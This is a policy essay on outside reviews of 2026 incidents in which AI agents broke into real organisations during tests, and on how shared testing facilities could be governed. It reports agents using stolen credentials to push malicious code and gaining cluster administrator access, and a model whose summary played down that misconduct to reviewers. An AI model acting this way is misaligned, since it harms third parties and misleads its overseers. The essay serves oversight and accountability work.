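For the first two visits, the reviewers had only about 285 transcripts, roughly 22 per cent of the eventual total. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers pointed out that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI provided a much broader one for the third visit. To check it, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the new set for the action that produced each one. It concluded that it had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the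 board, an estimate with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, given the sample size.

The reviewers could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. One of its summaries played down an agent's use of stolen credentials to submit malicious code, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the reviewers elsewhere.

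OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could say whether the redactions mattered, and it reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the text notes. METR also disclosed that it had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outside reviewers, and that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during editing, though it stands by its conclusions. The disclosure is unusually candid, and it is a strong argument against relying only on reviewers who need an invitation.

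Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network criticized the limits, saying the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this way (Fortune, 2026). The comparison is a good one because the US National Transportation Safety Board lets manufacturers contribute their expertise but decides the scope of an investigation itself.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, covering a longer period. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the prompt it gave the agents. METR does summarise the instructions, which told each agent to use only one specified vulnerability. OpenAI also engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings. CrowdStrike has the expertise to examine some of what METR's agreement excluded, but it was working as OpenAI's adviser.

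### The reviews still missing

In August, Anthropic said it planned to work with METR on an independent review of both its own incidents and the one at AISI. By 9 September it had signed an agreement covering its own incidents. The terms were broader than OpenAI's because Anthropic promised METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. No METR report on the incidents at either organisation was publicly known by early December, so there are no outside findings to compare with their own accounts.

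METR published two other assessments of Anthropic, which readers could mistake for the missing one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's own risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers.

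In mid-October, shortly before METR published either assessment, Anthropic gave it the same access to its systems as an employee has (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Jurkovic and colleagues had started work under older terms and did not have this access. METR could see more for its November assessment, but readers still had to take much of the result on trust.

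AISI had committed to an independent review in August, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. AISI (2026) published a follow-up on 23 October, but this was its own investigation into why Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic has analysed the same incident. Neither is disinterested, because AISI has some reason to emphasise the model's behaviour and Anthropic the design of the test, so it helps to have both accounts.

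### Irregular's postmortem

The company Irregular published findings from an internal investigation in August. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The post did not give the total number of incidents, any dates or the names of the people responsible for the repairs.

Woodward also saw a contradiction. Irregular described the public cases as one issue in a single scenario, then wrote that internet access had contributed to many incidents at several organisations. Both statements can be true if Irregular made two separate mistakes, but readers needed Anthropic's account to work that out.

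His complaint about the cause is harder to answer. Irregular attributed the matching name to human oversight, but also mentioned that the real domain was obscure and that someone can register a domain after a test has been designed. It didn't say which of these explained the incident. Rechecking old scenarios would help most with newly registered domains, though it might also catch a name that the first check missed.

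Irregular wrote that it had no evidence of a breach of a customer's systems. This may well be true, but the harmed organisations weren't its customers.

Other critics focused on monitoring. Irregular argued that there was too much traffic for people to review, yet listed more manual review among its main safeguards. These positions are compatible if software selects which runs people review. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec thought a testing company should have solved this problem before selling its services.

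The company did not answer The Record's questions about the post. A spokesperson had told Martin about a week earlier that the investigation was continuing, and that the incidents involved neither a sandbox escape nor "a sophisticated cyber action". Irregular also promised a white paper on secure testing, but gave no date in the post.

Irregular may have been much more forthcoming in private. A developer can demand logs under its contract and take its business elsewhere if it doesn't get them, but a company harmed by one of Irregular's tests can do neither because it isn't a customer.

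### Questions from the US Senate

Senator Blunt Rochester sent Meta 18 questions on 7 August. She asked about dates and approvals, and requested complete transcripts with the model's reasoning, its full instructions, and an explanation of how the network had been misconfigured. She also asked whether the task was solvable, whether Meta had rerun the model from earlier points to find out why it acted as it did, and which other systems it could have reached. Other questions covered whether Meta had told any federal agency and whether its models had broken in anywhere before.

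A full answer from Meta would let a competent outsider reconstruct most of the test. But Meta had no legal duty to meet the senator's deadline of 7 September or to publish its answer. Only a committee or subcommittee can issue a subpoena, not a single senator.

*OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (midian182) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. In a separate letter, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. METR had already disclosed several restrictions in its report. Hawley's subcommittee also took evidence from METR's president, Chris Painter. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about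 what AI systems have actually done.

### How public auditors examine EuroHPC

The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, audits EuroHPC's accounts every year. The court's powers come from the EU treaties, so EuroHPC can't refuse an audit or limit its scope.

The auditors can demand documents and carry out on-the-spot checks, including at organisations that receive EU money. EuroHPC has to give them access to its premises and electronic records, and include the same right of access in its contracts and grants. They can therefore check how the money is spent at a computing centre such as CSC in Finland, as well as at EuroHPC's offices in Luxembourg.

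The Court publishes its findings together with EuroHPC's reply, and in later reports it tracks what EuroHPC has done about earlier criticisms. The European Parliament then decides whether to grant "discharge", its formal approval of how EuroHPC carried out its budget. EuroHPC's management must act on Parliament's comments and report back if asked.

The Court's inspection powers are stronger than the consequences of its findings. Parliament can refuse discharge, but this carries no automatic penalty, and refusing it to the Council of the EU for many years has had little effect. Financial auditors can tell whether EuroHPC bought a machine lawfully, but they have no reason to read an AI model's transcripts.

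| Review | Who answers | To whom | On what evidence | With what consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI, voluntarily | The reviewers and, through them, the public | Records that OpenAI supplied | Damage to its reputation |
| Irregular's postmortem | Irregular | Its customers | Whatever it publishes or its contracts require | Lost business |
| AISI's reports | AISI | Ministers and Parliament | Mainly AISI's own records | Changes to its budget, leadership or powers |
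| Senate letter to Meta | Meta, voluntarily | One senator | Whatever Meta provides | Bad publicity, perhaps legislation |
| Audit of EuroHPC | EuroHPC, by law | The Court of Auditors and the European Parliament | Any relevant document, and visits | Published criticism and required follow-up |
| California's lawsuit | OpenAI, by law | A court | Documents and testimony that the court can order | Penalties and orders to change its testing |

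The founding agreement of a shared facility could give a technical inspector the Court's rights to enter, choose which records to examine and publish findings, and could require the operator to reply by a fixed date. Governments could make these rights a condition of testing at a commercial range. The inspector would also need the power, which auditors lack, to keep risky tests suspended until the fault is fixed.

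### What makes a reviewer independent

Several AI companies called in 2026 for outside evaluators to work inside them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, sets five conditions. METR's work at OpenAI came before the letter and met them only in part:

- **Independence.** Evaluators should have no significant other business with the developer, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and control their own text. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI's right to redact limited its control of the text.
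- **Different viewpoints.** A developer should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree openly. OpenAI had reviewers from two, who produced one report.
- **Transparency.** Developers should redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI could redact anything non-public. The Forum also wants evaluators to be able to go straight to the company's board.
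- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from lawsuits and funding that will survive an unflattering report. This wouldn't fully remove METR's worry about future invitations, since a developer can retaliate just by not inviting anyone.
- **Access.** Evaluators should be able to see what the developer's highly privileged employees can see, with exceptions for customers' data. METR had to ask OpenAI to fetch records.

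Evaluators could have this access and still learn little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the results useful now that key developers have promised access. METR's first two visits show the difference between access and evidence. The reviewers were in the building and talking to staff, but OpenAI had chosen the transcripts, so they couldn't tell how typical these were. They had much better evidence once they had a broader set and a way to measure what was missing. Other researchers still can't check METR's interpretation because the transcripts remain private.

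### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to keep some material from the public. A rival could use a model's raw reasoning to help train its own model. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 excerpts of such reasoning, though METR's private report contained more than 100. Transcripts of a break-in may also include working attack code and the victim's data.

These reasons for withholding evidence from the public are much weaker when applied to a vetted reviewer. Financial auditors don't publish every invoice they read, and the public relies on their judgement partly because the company can't stop them from reading the invoices. Heavy redaction therefore makes the reviewer's independence more important. Readers can at least tell how far they have to trust METR, because METR stated that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence.

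Time limits on redactions would ease the conflict between disclosure and confidentiality. Many technical details of a 2026 model will have little commercial value by 2028, and a software flaw is much less dangerous once its owner has fixed it. A developer could justify each redaction to the inspector and give a date for lifting it.

Developers may also fear that a frank report will be used against them in court. In aviation, American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, while the underlying facts remain available. A similar rule would encourage staff to speak openly, and harmed companies could still obtain the logs.

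### The records an outsider needs

The gaps in the 2026 reviews suggest what a shared facility should keep for every risky test:

| Record | What an outsider could learn | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, risk assessment, and the names of those who approved the test | Whether anyone had considered the risk with this model in mind | Tester |
| Exact model version, disabled safeguards and token limit, with a preserved copy of the model | Which system acted, and how it behaves when rerun | Developer |
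| Network settings, domain names and copies of the virtual machines, saved just before the run | Whether a connection was open | Vendor or operator |
| Prompts, reasoning, commands and results, with a time for each | What the model did and why | Tester and developer |
| Outgoing traffic and use of shared services | Whether the transcripts are complete and true | Operator |
| Alerts, who saw them and what they decided | Whether people responded reasonably | Whoever monitors the test |
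| Messages to affected organisations | When they learned of the problem | Whoever sent them |

METR's transcripts didn't give times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times.

The operator should keep its traffic records on machines that the model can't reach. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had administrator access to a cluster running the service that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the contents but can't rule it out.

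An inspector can check separate records against each other. Suppose the Finnish operator in the five-country case logged 1,000 outgoing connections. The inspector picks 100 at random and finds 92 of them in the transcripts. About 80 of the 1,000 are probably missing from the transcripts, so the inspector knows to ask for more. But if only three connections went to the Portuguese company, a random sample of 100 would miss all three about 73 per cent of the time. To find a rare break-in, the inspector has to compare every address with the list of authorised targets, which software can do quickly.

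No party to the test should hold the only copy of any record. Each party could keep its originals and send an encrypted copy to a custodian with no stake in the test, named in the facility's founding agreement or in the contract. Each party could also send the custodian a hash, or fingerprint, of each file so that later changes could be detected. A hash can't show that a record was accurate when it was made, so the inspector would still need to compare the transcripts with the traffic.

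The custodian could read the traffic logs at any time, since logs that record only addresses, times and volumes contain few trade secrets. For the transcripts, the developer, the tester and the custodian could each hold part of a key. Any two parts would be enough to decrypt them, so the developer couldn't block an inspection alone, nor could the custodian read the developer's secrets without another party's help. If the developer and the tester both refused, the inspector would need a court order. A year is a reasonable minimum for keeping the logs and transcripts, given that Anthropic took seven months to find its January incident.

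The arrangement would also give outsiders someone to contact. If the Portuguese company noticed an intrusion, it could send the custodian its network addresses and the dates. The custodian could search the traffic logs of every test it covers and tell the company whether any of those tests had reached its systems, and who ran them, without revealing anything about the model.

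## One common facility or many national ones

One custodian could hold the logs of many facilities, but countries could also share much more. They could put ranges, staff and test questions into one common laboratory, or keep national facilities and cooperate remotely. With a common laboratory, some of the parties that can stop a test today could no longer stop its members' tests, though the most powerful one probably still could.

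### Who can stop a test

A tester depends on another party if that party can stop its testing and no substitute is available before the tester's deadline. A developer that loses its testing vendor on Monday can't find another in time for a model release on Thursday, but it probably could for tests planned for next spring.

In August 2026, Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests, after its ranges had let several developers' models reach real organisations. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the vendor didn't plan to restore access until it had a new way of containing the models. The precaution was sensible, but a developer whose test needed the internet had to wait or go elsewhere. Other vendors exist, such as Gray Swan in Pittsburgh, and large developers have their own ranges. A replacement vendor would still have to build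 the scenarios and satisfy the developer that it could handle an unreleased model.

A cloud provider has little power over someone testing an open model, because the tester can copy the model to another provider's machines. The developer of a closed model decides which machines may hold the weights, so the tester can't switch providers without the developer's agreement.

The host state can order an operator to stop a job. The effect on EuroHPC's users depends on the size of the job. A small firm could get time on a machine in another country within four working days, while a large research project would have to go through peer review again.

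The developer's home state has the strongest hold over access to a model, as the US export controls of June 2026 showed. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026), by two AI governance researchers, describes the position of a country like Sweden, which can't build leading models alone. It needs a private company's consent and a foreign government's permission, which that government can withdraw. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, recommends that the EU's AI Office be able to evaluate models' hacking abilities in-house. The EU would then no longer have to rely on vendors and developers' own accounts, but the June controls would have cut off in-house testers too.

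| Party | How it can stop a test | Substitute | Time needed to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing vendor | Closes its range | Another vendor, or the developer's own range | Probably weeks |
| Cloud provider | Closes the account | Another provider | Days for an open model; for a closed one, whenever the developer agrees |
| Host state | Gives the operator an order | A machine in another country | Four working days for a small grant, much longer for a large one |
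| Developer's home state | Forbids foreign access | An open model of similar ability | Four to seven months, until open models catch up |

The last substitute, using an open model, is a poor one. It can show roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, but not how well a particular closed model's safeguards work.

### Three developers, one vendor

Engineers call a fault that takes out several systems together a common-cause failure. Suppose three developers each need a testing range for a year. Any vendor has a 10 per cent chance of a fault that lets models out, and separate vendors fail independently.

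| Developers affected | Three separate vendors | One shared vendor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 90% |
| One | 24.3% | 0% |
| Two | 2.7% | 0% |
| All three | 0.1% | 10% |
| Average number | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Sharing a vendor doesn't change the average number of accidents, but it makes a year with no accidents more likely, and also a year in which everyone has one.

If each affected developer harms one outside company, the average number of affected developers is a good measure of the total harm. Sharing is then better if the shared vendor is even slightly more careful than the separate ones. It could well be more careful, because three customers can together pay for one good monitoring team. If that team cut the chance of a fault to 4 per cent, the average would fall from 0.3 to 0.12.

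Losing all three ranges at once may be much worse than three times as bad, since governments would get no results on any new model. Count the harm as 1 for one affected developer, 2 for two and 10 for all three:

separate vendors: (0.243 × 1) + (0.027 × 2) + (0.001 × 10) = 0.307

shared vendor: 10 × the chance of a fault

On these numbers, sharing is better only if the shared vendor's chance of a fault is below 3.07 per cent, less than a third of the separate vendors' chance. At 4 per cent, sharing would be worse (0.4 compared with 0.307).

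Separate vendors are rarely independent, though. They may use the same open-source software or copy one another's habits. If each of three vendors has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and a shared cause accounts for 2 of those 10 percentage points, the chance that all three fail rises from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Anyone who pays extra for a second vendor should therefore check that it works differently from the first.

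The events of summer 2026 give some support to both sides. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had accidents at one vendor, Irregular, though Google's became public only in September. But AISI and OpenAI also lost control of models on their own ranges in July. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) counts the attack on Hugging Face among the shared vendor's incidents. That attack began at OpenAI's own facility, so the article makes sharing a vendor look worse than it was. Sharing also made the repair faster. Anthropic warned Irregular, which alerted OpenAI two days later. Three separate vendors with the same fault would each have had to find it themselves or read about it in the news.

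### How CERN is governed

Many proposals for a common facility are modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state one vote in the council, which decides most matters by simple majority. Approving a budget requires two thirds of the states voting, and admitting a new member requires the consent of every member state.

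Contributions to CERN depend mainly on national income. For 2026, its 25 member states together owe 1.23 billion Swiss francs, of which Germany's share is 20.4 per cent and Estonia's is 0.17 per cent. The thirteen smallest contributors together pay 12.5 per cent and could outvote the other twelve. The seventeen smallest pay 22.7 per cent and could adopt a budget. Small contributors couldn't do this in EuroHPC's votes on buying a machine, which are weighted by financial contribution.

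Large contributors to CERN can accept having one vote each partly because its convention excludes work for military requirements and obliges the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Germany therefore gets the same results as Estonia however the vote goes. A facility that tests models for hacking skills couldn't follow either rule fully, because defence ministries would be among its users and a complete account of how a model broke into a network would help attackers. If some results have to stay secret, members will argue about who sees them, and a country that pays a fifth of the budget may no longer accept one vote in 25.

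CERN also studies something that nobody owns. Companies sell it magnets and electronics, but they can't withhold the particles it studies. A testing facility would study products that belong to a few firms. A Chatham House essay on the idea of a CERN for AI notes that such a body would need privileged access to the firms' models and training data, and might fall under their influence. The essay also credits CERN's council with protecting the laboratory from individual states. The council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, and CERN's research continued. A testing facility that had a similar dispute with the United States could lose access to most of the models it was set up to test.

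### Four designs

#### A laboratory on the model of CERN

The proposal closest to a testing facility is an early one, the AI Safety Project suggested in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The project would have its own engineers and a lot of computing power, and would get models through agreements with the leading developers. It would therefore depend on developers' goodwill for model access, just as AISI does.

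Later authors mostly want a laboratory that builds models itself. The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. The proposed laboratory would cost €30 to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. That is €10 to €12 billion a year, roughly eight times what CERN's member states pay. Representatives of the member countries would make the strategic decisions, and an executive director would run daily business. The laboratory would publish its early models openly. Once models became too dangerous for that, it would license the weights to vetted firms, and it would keep the most dangerous models on its own servers, where customers could use them remotely.

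*CERN for AI*, an earlier report from the same think tank by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, suggested basing researchers at a single hub and computing at one to five hubs.

Petropoulos and colleagues call their proposal a CERN for AI, but they recommend an EU joint undertaking like EuroHPC rather than a treaty, because it could start sooner, accept private money and pay competitive salaries. Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, disagree with them about what makes CERN work. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, they credit its success to its binding treaty, purely public funding and physical concentration, among other things. They complain that the European Commission has called its gigafactories "akin to a CERN for AI" when the two have little in common. The joint undertaking wouldn't meet their standard for a CERN for AI either.

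A treaty can give a laboratory stable funding for decades, but it is slow to take effect. CERN's convention opened for signature in July 1953 and entered into force 15 months later. At that pace, a treaty ready for signature today would take effect in March 2028, when today's models would be long out of date. For testing, it makes more sense to start with a quicker arrangement and negotiate the treaty later.

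#### A consortium of middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is written for "bridge powers", its term for countries with good researchers and some computing, but too little to keep up with the United States and China alone. Such countries can adopt foreign models and become dependent, or avoid them and fall behind. The paper recommends that they build models together. It estimates that the leading computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion by 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, a sum few of them could afford alone.

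They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than those two. The figure includes people who left for California long ago, so it reflects how many might be persuaded to return, which is much higher than the number available.

In June 2026, just after the US export controls, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* that competing seriously would take about $500 billion over four years, some 3 million advanced chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Leicht counts himself among the sceptics and says some readers will take the plan as proof that it can't work. He expects the United States to tempt members away with data centres and exemptions from export controls, so members would have to commit money and equipment they couldn't take back.

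Other versions differ on who leads and who gets the models. Public AI (2025) calls its plan for a multilateral laboratory an "Airbus for AI", after the European aircraft maker. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) uses the same slogan and proposes making the basic models free for everyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends a partnership of allies led by the United States, which would leave the other members as dependent on Washington as before.

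Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey rightly argue that owning a model gives governments a say in how it is trained, which testing access does not. But members would still need to test American and Chinese models, because both members' companies and attackers would use them. Members would also be judging a model they had paid for. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, put senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France in this situation. Criminals were exploiting a fictional model whose developer the government had funded. Officials found it hard to act against the developer because that meant admitting their own failure, and they had no reliable assessment of the model except the developer's.

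#### A federation of national institutes

The international network that already runs joint tests is a loose federation. Each member keeps its own staff and machines and negotiates its own access to models. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* discusses what would make the network more than a loose federation, including a secretariat, joint funding and tiers of membership. It also discusses whether China or AI companies should take part.

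Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says that the network isn't designed for political action, but recommends that governments build on it for emergencies, with shared warnings and response teams that can work across borders. That would be a modest and fairly cheap improvement, though it would not give anyone a new right to access a model.

#### A scheme backed by the United Nations

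The UN's plans are meant to help countries that have very little computing. Capacity Media's *UN experts propose global AI framework to foster equitable development* describes the report that started them, in which a UN advisory body called for a global fund and a network to provide researchers with computing and data. The Secretary-General's later report sets out voluntary ways to pay for this. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, the aim is for every country to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity".

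In New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named a target of $3 billion (UN Geneva, 2026). That is 0.6 per cent of Leicht's estimate and wouldn't buy a leading model, but it could let a country like Kenya run the tests it designs. So far, Singapore has run them for Kenya.

| Proposal | Money | Members | Seat | Votes | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues | €30–35 billion over three years | EU and associated European countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | A central hub and several computing hubs | Partly by investment, with a supermajority for major decisions | Open, licensed or remote, depending on the danger; full members see the sensitive work |
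| Abecassis and colleagues | No total given | Bridge powers, to be agreed | A few core facilities | Left to the founders | Left to the founders |
| Leicht | About $500 billion over four years | The EU, Canada and Australia at first | Several cities | Full votes only for the core coalition | Guaranteed, with a lower level for countries that only pay |
| Network of institutes | Each member pays for its own work | Nine countries and the EU | None; Britain coordinates | None that bind a member | Each member negotiates its own |
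| UN scheme | A $3 billion target | Open to countries worldwide | Centres in many countries | Not settled | Computing and data, with no right to closed models |

### Arguments over a single facility

Supporters of a common facility usually begin with cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that countries could share the expense of one large cluster, and that development might be easier to secure in a single institution. These arguments are persuasive for training models, but a common facility for testing would save little on machines because testing needs much less computing. The hacking tasks in the institutes' third joint exercise would have cost only thousands of dollars per model.

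A common facility would save more on people. Ten institutes with ten specialists each can't all cover biology, hacking and a dozen languages while also maintaining a range, but one institute with a hundred could. Some specialists won't want to move. CERN deals with this by bringing in scientists for a while and sending them home with what they have learned. A federation can use specialists where they are, as Australia did when it drew on five outside groups for one joint exercise (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

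A common facility could also give small countries equal access to the building, but developers might give it less access to their models than they give national facilities. A company that trusts AISI with a reduced-safeguard model may refuse to share it with a laboratory that has staff from 25 countries, leaving all members with very little access. Members could, however, bargain as a bloc. Chatham House points out that AI companies want the trust of governments as customers. A company would therefore find it harder to refuse 25 governments acting together than to refuse one.

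CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, prefers one standard to overlapping national tests. Developers would find one set of tests easier to plan for. But a single laboratory would have no colleagues elsewhere to catch its mistakes, whereas Singapore had them in the institutes' first joint test.

Opponents of a common facility worry about espionage. A laboratory that held several companies' unreleased models would attract every capable intelligence service, and some might already have people on the staff. The laboratory needn't hold the weights, though, since developers can keep them on their own servers or in a secure enclave. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* also urges governments not to let security concerns get in the way of safety-critical work. Keeping the weights elsewhere protects the models better than it protects the findings. Sending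 all members a report on how to break into hospital computer systems would be risky, but limiting it to some would give up equal access.

A council of many governments might also be slow. The officials in Shamir and colleagues' exercises found that international negotiations took too long once the crisis had started. The usual remedy is to let a director act within limits the council has set beforehand. CERN's directors-general must not take instructions from any government, and a testing facility could give its director the same independence, along with the power to stop any run immediately. This should work for emergencies, but it is less likely to work when the director wants to announce that a member country's leading company has built a dangerous model.

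A single facility is also a single target for attackers, and one fault there could halt everyone's tests, as with the shared vendor. A second site would help if it had a different operator and different software, since the same software might have the same fault.

Finally, the host state could use its police to close the building. CERN's convention requires an agreement with each host state on the laboratory's immunities and its special relations with that state, which protects it against ordinary interference. A facility with several sites could also keep working if one host turned hostile. American developers might be more willing to bring their models to a site in the United States, but the US government could then both close the building and withdraw the models.

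On balance, governments have more to gain from pooling specialists, secret test questions and bargaining power than from putting all their ranges in one place. They could pool these through two or three shared ranges run by different operators. None of these designs gives governments a right of access to American models. They would need a separate agreement for that, and would do better to negotiate it jointly.

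### What governments had done by late 2026

Governments have funded shared computing, but none is publicly known to have funded a common laboratory for testing advanced models. The EU has done the most. CZELO's *Outcomes of the EU Competitiveness Council in December* records that ministers approved the change to EuroHPC's rules on 9 December 2025, which opened the way for the gigafactories. Most of the public money for them was still uncommitted when bidding opened in July. The Commission has also started piloting RAISE, a scheme for pooling AI resources for scientists. According to the Commission's announcement, which EACCNY reprinted, RAISE will grow under the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. CITADEL Range also has EU funding, but mainly for training people.

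Most of the rest consists of declarations. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the country would work on AI security with other middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Neither the network's testing guidance in July nor the renewed partnership with Canada in October came with a joint budget. The UN had a target for its fund but no announced pledges. The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network, and that Guterres had yet to present his recommendations for the fund.

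BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition at the G7 summit in June, and that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed the United States could lead one. Later that month the EU joined Pax Silica, a US initiative to secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing for AI, despite France's initial opposition. Brookings counts 24 signatories and concludes that middle powers fall back on Washington's framework because they haven't built their own. When the EU joined, the US export controls on Anthropic's models were either still in force or had only just ended.
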